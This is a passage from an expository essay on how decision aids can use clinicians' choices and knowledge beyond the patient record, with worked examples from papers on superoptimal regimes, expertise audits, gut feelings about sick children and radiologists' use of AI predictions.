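The four situations are equally common, so gamblers win 15% of the time by following their inclination and would win 45% of the time by going against it. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors test the casino by paying gamblers to play a machine picked at random. Half of these gamblers end up with the machine they wanted and half with the other, so each machine pays out 30% of the time in the test. The casino passes, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either machine.

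What would help is to compare the options separately for people with each inclination. If $x'$ is what a person is about to do, and $Y_x$ is the payout that option $x$ would bring, the best action is

$$\arg\max_x \; E[\,Y_x \mid X = x'\,].$$

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee call this the *counterfactual decision criterion*. It is never worse on average than the best rule that ignores the inclination, and the two perform equally well if no hidden factor affects both the choice and the payout. The person doesn't need to know what the hidden factor is, or even that it exists.

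To learn the criterion from experience, a researcher interrupts people just before they act, records what they were about to do, and then assigns the action at random. If someone wavers, only their last inclination counts. In simulations of the casino, a learning program that recorded inclinations came to pick the better machine, while the standard program, which didn't record them, did no better than a coin flip however long it played.

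The casino is an extreme case because its owners rigged the payouts against people's instincts. Diseases are not designed to mislead doctors, so in medicine the criterion will probably more often favour following the clinician's choice for some patients but not others.

Using the clinician's choice as evidence also has a practical drawback, because someone has to ask the clinician every time. Bareinboim and colleagues work out how a system should use a limited number of such questions. Their example is a self-driving car that may ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the driving time. A system that never asks is easier to run, but it loses accuracy wherever the person knows something that the sensors miss.

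### Superoptimal regimes and super-policies

In medical statistics, a *regime* is a rule for assigning treatments, and the "optimal" regime is the best rule that uses only the patient's record. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, define a *superoptimal regime*, which also uses the treatment the doctor would have chosen. In their example, someone asks the doctor whether they would send the patient to intensive care if it were up to them, and records the answer as one more fact about the patient. The regime then recommends the treatment with the best expected outcome among patients with the same record and the same answer. It can't do worse than the optimal regime because, as in the four-group example, choosing the best treatment for each subgroup is at least as good as choosing one treatment for everyone.

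With two treatments, a hospital may be able to find the superoptimal regime from data it already has. It needs the results of usual care, where doctors chose, and the results that each treatment would have if everyone received it, which a randomised trial can supply. Take patients with a given record, and suppose the doctor wants intensive care. Compare usual care with a policy of sending no one. Patients whom the doctor would have kept on the ward get the same treatment under both policies, so any difference comes from those whom the doctor would have sent. If the policy of sending no one does better than usual care, the doctor's decisions to send patients are doing harm on average, and the rule should overrule them. In general, writing $A$ for the doctor's choice and $L$ for the record, the rule overrules a choice $a'$ when

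$$E(Y^{1-a'} \mid L=l) > E(Y \mid L=l),$$

where $Y^{1-a'}$ is the outcome under the opposite treatment. Otherwise it follows the doctor.

Suppose that 85% of patients with a certain record survive under usual care, 75% would survive if no one went to intensive care, and 83% would survive if everyone did. Either blanket policy would do worse than the doctors, so the rule leaves the decision to them. If sending everyone would instead raise survival to 88%, the rule would send everyone, because the patients doctors keep on the ward would, on average, do better in intensive care.

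The same method works on the casino figures. If everyone plays the left-hand machine, 30% win. Half of them wanted that machine anyway and win 15% of the time, so the other half must win 45% of the time to bring the average up to 30%. This shortcut does not work in general when there are more than two options, and a study then has to record intentions before it randomises. Some *patient preference trials* already ask patients which treatment they want, then assign them at random to one treatment, the other, or their own choice.

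If the record contains everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, the superoptimal and optimal regimes are identical. Stensrud and colleagues point out that this provides a test of the record, because if using the doctor's choice improves outcomes, the record must be missing something important. The hospital can then ask doctors what they were responding to and start recording it, which would improve decisions further.

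Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call a rule of this kind a *super-policy*, and they include a small example that shows how it can use a choice without agreeing with it. Each case has a recorded feature $S$ and a hidden feature $U$, which are independent and equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action $A$ is also 0 or 1. In medical terms, $S$ could be a test result, $U$ something that only the doctor can see, and $A$ whether the patient gets the treatment. The reward is

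$$R = 8(A-0.5)(S-0.2)(U-0.3),$$

so treating is better than not treating when $S$ and $U$ are equal, and worse when they differ. The doctor treats when $U$ appears to be 1, regardless of $S$, and is sometimes mistaken. The formulas in the paper give these average rewards:

| How often the doctor's choice matches $U$ | Doctor alone | Record alone | Record and doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
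| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When the doctor always reads $U$ correctly, the super-policy follows the doctor if $S$ is 1 and does the opposite if $S$ is 0. It uses the doctor's choice as a measurement of $U$ and combines it with $S$ better than the doctor does. A doctor who is always wrong about $U$ is just as useful, because the super-policy only has to flip the answer.

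A clinician who is right about $U$ between 30% and 70% of the time does not improve on the record. At 60%, the clinician's choice still gives some information about $U$, but too little to change which action is better. The same thing happened in the altered four-group example, where a clinician's call was informative but made no difference.

Wang and colleagues also give conditions for strict gains. In diagnosis, their conditions for beating the clinician and for beating the record are the two given above. For beating both at once, they require both conditions to hold for the same recorded features, which is stricter than necessary. In the original four-group example, the two conditions hold for different test results, and the combined rule still gets 750 right, against 700 for the clinician or the record alone.

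### Honest calls from clinicians who may be overruled

All of these rules take as input what the clinician would have done. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, doubt that clinicians will keep reporting this reliably. People have little reason to state a choice that has no effect, or even to think it through, and repeated overruling may make their answers worse. The aid would then apply what it learned from careful choices to careless ones, and the guarantee in step 3 would no longer hold.

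Deliberate misreporting is mainly a problem for rules that reverse the clinician. An honest call gets the patient what the clinician thinks best if the rule follows the clinician, and makes no difference if the rule ignores the clinician. But a clinician who notices the rule reversing their calls can get the treatment they prefer by asking for the other one. The aid can avoid this by never reversing a call. The dominance argument still holds, because "always follow" and "ignore" remain among the candidate rules. In Wang's example, with a doctor who always reads $U$ correctly, this restriction lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.88, still above 0.60 for the doctor and 0.40 for the record.

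Loss of effort is harder to prevent. In the original four-group example, the best rule diagnoses every patient with a negative test as healthy, whatever the clinician thinks. Clinicians who realise this may stop examining those patients carefully. This does no harm at first, but if the test later becomes less reliable and the clinician's judgement becomes worth following, the recorded diagnoses may be too careless to show it.

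One way to make sure that recorded choices reflect what clinicians would really do is to take them from real actions. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a computer in a car's steering wheel that senses which way the driver turns and decides whether to keep or change the direction. Skalnes assumes that the computer senses the choice accurately, which is plausible for a steering wheel but less so for a doctor's stated intention. Even real actions can mislead when decisions come in sequence. If the computer changes the driver's turn signal, the driver then steers in response to the changed signal, so the steering no longer shows what an unaided driver would have done.

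Many treatments involve such sequences, and Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud's *initiation regimes* deal with both problems. The clinician decides on treatment until an algorithm takes over and makes all later decisions, using the record and the clinician's earlier choices. The switching point can differ from patient to patient, and researchers estimate from data when switching is best. The options include never switching, which is usual care, and switching at the start, which leaves every decision to the algorithm. The best initiation regime is therefore at least as good on average as either of these, and sometimes strictly better.

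Such a regime makes sense when the clinician's advantage shrinks over time. Early in treatment, a physician may notice frailty, subtle symptoms or a patient's reluctance to take the drug, none of which is in the record. Later, the record contains test results and the response to treatment, so the algorithm has more information.

The design removes most of the reporting problem because it learns from decisions that took effect, and after the switch no one has to say what they would have done. The exception is the moment of switching, when the best regime also uses the clinician's choice, which it may then overrule. A clinician who treats many patients could learn which choices trigger a switch and avoid them. Laurendeau and colleagues show that a rule that kept asking for the clinician's choice after the switch would be at least as good in theory. But using that rule would require knowing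 how clinicians choose after the algorithm has changed the course of treatment, and it would bring back the reporting problem.

A randomised trial and records of usual care are enough to learn when to switch between clinician and algorithm for a single decision between two treatments. They are not enough for a sequence of decisions, because neither shows what happens when clinicians start the treatment and an algorithm finishes it. Laurendeau and colleagues propose a trial in which patients begin in usual care and enter the randomised part at random times. With two decisions and two options at each, this takes seven trial arms instead of four. Some existing studies come close to this design. In one, researchers followed 856 women aged 45 to 64 and randomly selected some of those with frequent or severe hot flushes to be offered treatment.

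Initiation regimes also resemble some existing practice. In a 1998 trial by Poller and colleagues, either physicians or a computer program set patients' doses of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. For 79% of the patients in the computer group, physicians chose the dose for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for the clinicians to trust it. The computer group's clotting measurements were closer to target than those of the physicians' group. The trial had no group that the program dosed from the first day, so we can't tell whether the physicians' three weeks helped.

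To test the method, Laurendeau and colleagues simulated two decisions in the treatment of chronic back pain, first between a drug and self-care, then between exercise with manual therapy and a form of psychological therapy. On a score where higher is better, usual care averaged 9.80, the best algorithm that used only the record 9.88, and the initiation regime 10.10. When they changed how a hidden factor altered the effects of the treatments, the averages became 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. Using the clinicians' choices thus added 0.22 in one simulation and 0.68 in the other. The size of this gain depends on how much the simulated physicians knew that the record lacked, which the researchers had set.

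## What clinicians know that the record lacks

Researchers can choose how much physicians know beyond the record in a simulation, but in a hospital they have to measure it. They can do this by comparing patients whose records are identical. If the patients the clinician judges ill turn out to be ill more often than those the clinician judges healthy, the clinician must be using information that is not in the record. Let $p(x,h)$ again be the proportion with disease among patients with context $x$ and call $h$. The clinician's intuition adds information wherever $p(x,+)$ and $p(x,-)$ differ.

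This definition excludes some of what people usually call intuition. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance without being able to explain how, but an aid with the same photograph could in principle learn that skill from the dermatologist's past choices. Feeling sure doesn't count either, unless the clinician is right more often when sure. Differences between decisions can also be noise. *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns*, a qualitative study, identified fatigue as one influence on how doctors respond to a worried parent. A tired doctor may decide differently from a rested one without knowing anything more about the child. The term $C$ in the lens model comes close to this definition, but it also includes non-linear use of the recorded cues, which a better model could copy.

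### Broken legs

The classic example of knowledge outside the record comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians with formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction. A sound formula can leave out broken legs because they are so rare.

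Meehl warned that people see too many broken legs. A fracture is easy to verify and nearly always keeps a person at home, whereas a clinician's reason for overruling a formula is often much vaguer. Suppose a formula is right about 80 patients in 100 and a clinician overrules it for 10 of them. If the formula was wrong about only 4 of the 10, the clinician corrects four errors and adds six, so accuracy falls to 78%. Overruling it for three patients, all with unmistakable reasons, would raise accuracy to 83%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Without data on how two forecasters' predictions relate, replacing one's prediction with the other's is sure to be safe only when the second forecaster is certain.

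People have rarely predicted better than a formula, even when they had more information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies that compared human judgement with a formula or another mechanical rule, on questions from medical diagnosis to parole. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human was better in 8. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or profession, that would identify where extra information helps.

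But a clinician can lose to a formula and still know something that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple model in which the outcome is

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1,$$

where $X$ is in the record, $U$ is something that only the expert can observe, and $\varepsilon_1$ is chance. The algorithm predicts $X$. One expert uses both pieces of evidence, but crudely, and predicts $\text{sign}(X) + \text{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$, where each sign is +1 or −1 and $\varepsilon_2$ is the expert's own noise. Another expert has no insight into $U$ and predicts $\text{sign}(X) + \varepsilon_2$.

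Suppose that $X$ and $U$ are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that $\varepsilon_2$ has a variance of 0.5. Leaving out the unavoidable error from $\varepsilon_1$, the average squared error is 1 for the algorithm, 1.31 for the expert with insight and 1.90 for the expert without it. Both experts are less accurate than the algorithm, but the expert with insight could improve its predictions.

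### An audit for expertise

To find out which kind of expert a hospital has, Alur and colleagues propose a test that works as follows.

1. For each past patient, collect the recorded evidence, the clinician's decision and the outcome.
2. Match patients into pairs whose records are identical or as close as possible.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one the clinician made for the other. Leave the outcomes alone.
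4. Count the errors in the swapped data. Repeat the whole shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the proportion of shuffles that have fewer errors than the real decisions, counting ties as half.

If the decisions contain nothing beyond the record, shuffling them among patients with identical records should not systematically change the number of errors. If almost every shuffle has more errors than the real data, the clinicians were telling apart patients whom no algorithm could distinguish from the same record. The test doesn't require a model of how clinicians think or a particular algorithm to compare them with.

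The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared physicians' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine items, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. Admission counted as the correct decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met at least one of these criteria.

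| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the physicians. Admitting everyone who scores above 1, in line with clinical guidelines, gives up one point of sensitivity and gains nine of specificity. The swap test nevertheless found that the physicians knew something more:

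| Pairs compared | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first four rows, the patients in each pair match exactly on all nine items. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Of the 1,000 pairs, 44 met these conditions, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome.

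That is strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but it does not show that the information was very useful. The other 956 pairs provide no evidence either way, partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone. The result also does not show that the information was hard to put into words. For example, the researchers suggest that a physician might have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out but a form could easily include.

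The decision to admit a patient may also have influenced the outcome, since an admitted patient is more likely to receive urgent treatment than the same patient at home. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small because a specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the treatment, and because they counted readmissions among the patients who went home. The effect of admission could still account for part of the result.

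### Finding the patients whom judgement helps

Exact matching fails once the record grows. Even with nine coarse items, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 distinct groups, most with only a handful of people. No two X-rays are identical at all. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical records with records that *look* the same to a chosen class of models, $\mathcal{F}$. A group $S$ of patients qualifies if no model in the class can predict the outcome within it:

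$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

with $\alpha$ close to zero. After dividing all patients into such groups, the method fits a separate regression in each one to predict the outcome from the clinician's judgement $\hat Y$. A new patient's prediction comes from the regression for their group. Where the judgement is uninformative, the regression gives it no weight.

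The method's average squared error in a group is lower than that of any model in the class by at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2 - 2\alpha$. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and the clinician calls half of them ill and is right for 70% of patients. The covariance is then 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement, ignoring the $2\alpha$ allowance, is 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

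Looking the same to a class of models is a weaker condition than having the same record. A clinician may add to the models' predictions because of evidence they lack or because of greater skill with evidence they share. An experiment on chest X-rays isolates skill, because the radiologists had only the images that the models had. It put eight networks trained on the CheXpert images through that dataset's 500-case test, with its panel of five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists were about as good as the networks overall at detecting a collapsed lung, or part of one. However, all eight networks gave a positive answer for the same 148 patients, 29.6% of the total. The published rates for that group correspond to these counts:

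| Reader | Collapse found, of 106 | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight networks | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every network in this group. This holds on their measure, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives all patients the same answer. But two radiologists were ahead by one patient in correct diagnoses, and the third was behind by nine.

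The radiologists' calls were still informative. The panel found a collapse in 59% of the patients the second radiologist cleared and in 78% of those the same radiologist flagged. Both figures are above one half, so the call would not change the more likely diagnosis, but it could matter to a hospital that wants to avoid unnecessary treatment. Using the panel's readings as the reference also favours the radiologists somewhat, because the panel members are their colleagues, read the same images and probably share some of their habits.

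Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the patients with bleeding. They used small decision trees as the model class, which produced seven groups. The physicians' decisions were related to the outcome within groups, but adding them to the prediction for 724 new patients lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136. The 95% intervals (0.128 to 0.161 and 0.121 to 0.154) largely overlap, and the study found no significant gain.

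A hospital could also use the groups to determine who decides. For each group, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy that consulted the physician in a single group, and so automated 86% of decisions, caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission. It admitted 53.6% of those who didn't, whereas the physicians admitted 77.0%. However, the researchers compared all the policies on the same 724 patients, which overstates the performance of those that come out well. In the full sample, admitting everyone with a score above 2 had a sensitivity of 97% and admitted 57% of the patients who didn't need it, so the physician may have contributed little to this policy's results. The policy's sensitivity is also below the 99% expected under clinical guidelines.

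### Gut feelings about sick children

Family doctors see many feverish children, very few of whom are seriously ill. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) studied 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders for a recent illness. At the end of each visit, before any further tests, the doctor recorded two judgements. The *clinical impression* was whether the illness seemed serious from the history, observation and examination. The *gut feeling* was a sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Twenty-one of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection.

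The interesting cases are the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious on clinical assessment. Six of them had a serious infection after all. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of those six and about 44 of the 3,363 others. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common a sign is among the ill than among the healthy, is

$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5.$$

That is a very high value for a clinical sign. But serious infection was so rare that a gut feeling raised the probability of it only from about 0.2% to about 4%. Acting on the feeling could have caught serious infections in two more children while raising 44 false alarms, a trade-off most parents would probably accept. The high value depends on just two children, though, and its 95% interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

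This design is less strict than the swap test because it compares a doctor's feeling with the same doctor's overall assessment, not with everything a record could contain. An aid might have detected the same warning signs without the feeling. The strongest trigger was a history of convulsions, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 80, though this estimate is very imprecise. A parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones multiplied the odds by about 27, or 36 after accounting for examination findings. Drowsiness, changes in breathing and weight loss also made a gut feeling more likely. More experienced doctors reported fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate, perhaps because they had learned to include these signs in their ordinary assessment.

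Two other studies are less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* examined 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 3.1, enough to raise a child's risk from 28% to about 55%, and was less useful when it came from trainees. A sense of reassurance, the impression that the illness would pass on its own, was more useful, with a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the absence of infection.

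The other study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, bears more directly on what a learning aid would gain. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 general practices in England. Recorded symptoms and signs, such as shortness of breath, pallor and chest crackles, contributed to the doctors' gut feelings. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, gut feeling was not associated with whether a child returned in a worse condition. One possible reason is that doctors prescribed antibiotics and referred children to hospital more often when they had a gut feeling, and if that helped, those children would have done better than expected. A simpler explanation is that the recorded signs already contained everything useful in the feeling, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

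### When the aid gets the missing evidence

A machine could receive much of what clinicians know beyond today's records. A medication list would show the blood thinners, a microphone could pick up the parent's worry, and a camera might detect drowsiness or laboured breathing. Each new source makes the test of intuition harder to pass, because the patients being compared must be alike in more ways. Clinicians might still know something more, since in the Flemish data all the recorded features together, including the parents' concern, explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The other two thirds could be insight or noise, and we can distinguish them only by looking at patients' outcomes.

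The clinician's judgement can still be useful when the aid has the same evidence, as the chest X-rays show. But an advantage in skill lasts only until someone builds a better network, and the eight networks in that comparison date from 2021 or earlier. An advantage in information can last however much the network improves, until someone records the missing fact.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, found that radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays added information to the output of all five image models they tested, and that each model added information to the reports. The X-rays came from a hospital database, and the outcome to be predicted was the result of blood tests for heart problems, so the standard of correctness did not depend on anyone's reading of the image. They estimated how well an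 ideal user could predict that result from a model's output alone, and then from the output and the report together. These estimates are upper limits on what a real user could achieve. Part of the radiologists' contribution may have come from outside the image, since a radiologist in a working hospital often knows why the patient needed an X-ray.

Reports and notes complicate such comparisons because clinicians write them. A note that reads "looks unwell, mother very worried" already records a clinician's intuition. If an aid that reads the notes gains nothing from the clinician's call, the notes may already contain the clinician's judgement. The aid would lose that judgement if the hospital stopped asking clinicians to examine patients. A fairer audit would compare the call with evidence that does not depend on the clinician's judgement, such as the image itself or a recording of the conversation.

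Even with a complete record, a formula fitted to past patients would miss some broken-leg cases, because it can't use a fact that hardly any of those patients shared. A clinician can use general knowledge to recognize that such a fact changes the prediction. Any advantage here comes from knowing what a rare fact means, so an aid with broad knowledge of the world might match it.

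## How the quality of the context changes the result

In the four-group example, the record held a single test result, which was always present, correct and relevant. Entries in hospital records can be missing, wrong or irrelevant, like an old knee X-ray in a patient with a cough. These faults limit what an aid can do with the record alone. Whether the aid can help a particular clinician also depends on how much the record adds to what that clinician already knows.

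### What evidence adds for someone who already knows a lot

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the *value of information* of a piece of evidence $S$ as the largest reduction in the expected cost of errors that $S$ makes possible:

$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta} E[\,L(Y, \delta(S))\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the patient's true state, $\delta$ is a rule that turns the evidence into a decision, and $L$ is the loss from that decision for that patient. $L_0$ is the expected loss of the best decision that ignores the evidence and so is the same for every patient.

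In the four-group example, 450 of the 1,000 patients are ill, so the best policy without evidence is to call everyone healthy, which produces 450 errors. The clinician makes 300 errors, so the clinician's information prevents 150. The test alone also produces 300 errors, so it prevents 150 too. The best rule that uses both produces 250 errors, so together they prevent 200.

For a clinician who already has information $H$, the relevant quantity is the *marginal value* of the aid's information $A$:

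$$v(A \mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H)$$

In the example this is 200 − 150 = 50. The test is worth much less to this clinician than by itself, because the clinician also gets right most of the patients it diagnoses correctly. The clinician's marginal value to the aid, $v(H \mid A)$, is defined the same way. The earlier condition for beating the clinician is that $v(A \mid H)$ is above zero, and the condition for beating the record is that $v(H \mid A)$ is above zero. In the altered version of the example, where the best rule always agreed with the test, $v(A \mid H)$ was 150 and $v(H \mid A)$ was zero.

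Evidence can also be more useful in combination than alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the clinician and the aid each flag 70% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. A flag from either raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the clinician and the aid make unrelated errors because they use separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83%. But if the aid reads the same X-ray as the clinician and always flags the same patients, the second flag leaves the probability at 6.5%.

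Amin's group measure this redundancy with a simple model. They treat the evidence about a patient as a large pool of independent, equally informative cues, of which the clinician sees some and the aid sees some. The *information overlap* is the share of the aid's cues that the clinician already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cues that both have}}{\text{cues that the aid has}}$$

Suppose the clinician and the aid each have 20 cues, and general knowledge of the disease gives the clinician the equivalent of 5 more. Expected squared error is inversely proportional to the total number of cues. If no cues overlap, the aid raises the clinician's total from 25 to 45 and could cut the error by 44%. If 15 of the aid's 20 cues overlap with the clinician's ($\lambda = 0.75$), the aid adds only 5 new cues, which could cut the error by 17%.

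Even that is out of reach if the aid reports a single number, such as a probability, because the number mixes the new cues with the old ones. With $n_A$ cues for the aid and $n_H$ for the clinician, a perfect reasoner can extract only the equivalent of

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/n_A - \lambda^2/n_H}$$

new cues from the number. In the example this is about 2.9 cues instead of 5, and the error falls by 10%. An aid that showed its evidence as well as its conclusion could therefore be more useful to an expert.

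A better model does not necessarily overlap less with the clinician. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share that clinicians already use stays roughly constant, and so does $\lambda$. Overlap changes when the pool changes, for example when the hospital adds a new sensor. The random draw is a strong assumption, and it may understate the overlap for an aid that learns from clinicians' choices, because such an aid is likely to pick up the cues they already use.

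In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues had people make decisions with and without AI models that differed in how much they added to the information people already had. The models that added more improved people's decisions more. The participants were crowd workers, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors.

### History and machine predictions in an experiment with radiologists

People can also waste useful evidence. Amin's group prove that, for measures such as squared error, the actual gain from an aid equals its marginal value minus a penalty for mistakes in using it. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the clinician does worse with the aid than without it.

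Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied both quantities in that subtraction. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reanalyzes the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

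Every radiologist saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It gave the radiologists new information, while the AI, the CheXpert network, based its predictions only on the X-ray they could already see.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 per condition, and saw no patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

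The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality. The main results cover two broad ones, airspace opacity (a whitened area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between each radiologist's probability and the panel's yes-or-no judgment, so a radiologist who gave 30% for an abnormality the panel considered present had a gap of 0.70.

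With the X-ray alone, the average gap was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions changed it by +0.003, which is within the noise, and combining the two brought no extra benefit. The history effect is statistically significant but small, and it shrinks or disappears under some of the researchers' own checks:

| Way of scoring the readings | Gap with X-ray alone | Change with history | Standard error |
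|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.226 | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| Panel's average probability instead of yes or no | 0.183 | −0.007 | 0.003 |
| Panel counts an abnormality as present above 30%, not 50% | 0.250 | −0.011 | 0.004 |
| Only cases where the panel was clearly on one side | 0.138 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Radiologists' probabilities recalibrated first | 0.187 | −0.002 | 0.003 |
| Reference from other participants who saw the history | 0.214 | −0.014 | 0.004 |
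| Reference from other participants who saw only the X-ray | 0.208 | +0.003 | 0.004 |

In the last two rows, seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' readings closer to those of other readers who had seen it, but no closer to those of readers who had only the X-ray. We would expect this if the history is informative, but it would also happen if the history pushed everyone who read it towards the same conclusion, right or wrong. Without a biopsy or some other independent outcome, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

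The AI's failure to help is more surprising. Its AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, although it beat fewer than half when the reference was the consensus of the other participants. Seeing the AI's predictions also moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to them. A simple regression that combined each radiologist's own probability with the AI's did better still, with an AUROC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. This regression is a rule of the kind described earlier, with the clinician's judgment as one of its inputs.

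To find out what went wrong, Agarwal's group modelled how radiologists revised their probabilities. Write $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. The model is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{with AI}}) = b \cdot E + d \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{alone}})$$

where $E$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's prediction changes the odds. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and would count in $E$ only what the AI adds to their own reading. The estimates were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by four. The right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would say about 30%.

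Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. About 15% of the cases in the main analysis were positive. Suppose the AI gives 30% for a patient whom the radiologist, working alone, had put at 60%. Taken by itself, 30% is twice the usual rate and would be a reason to raise the estimate. But the AI usually gives patients like this one a much higher figure, so the radiologist should lower it. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their probabilities when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, while a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered them.

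The researchers estimated that this mistake reversed the direction of the update in 22.5% of readings, and in those the AI widened the gap by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the radiologists' assumption gave the right direction for the update without exaggerating the evidence, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the assumption gave the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the gap grew by 0.032. These effects roughly cancel, so the average was close to zero.

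Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, given what radiologists cost and how they actually behave. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The network dates from 2019, so the exact shares are out of date, but radiologists' difficulty in discounting evidence they share with the AI is not specific to that network.

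### When the record is wrong

The radiologists in that experiment read genuine histories, but the four-group example can show the effect of errors. Suppose the laboratory gets every test right, but whoever copies the result into the record reverses it for a random fraction $q$ of patients.

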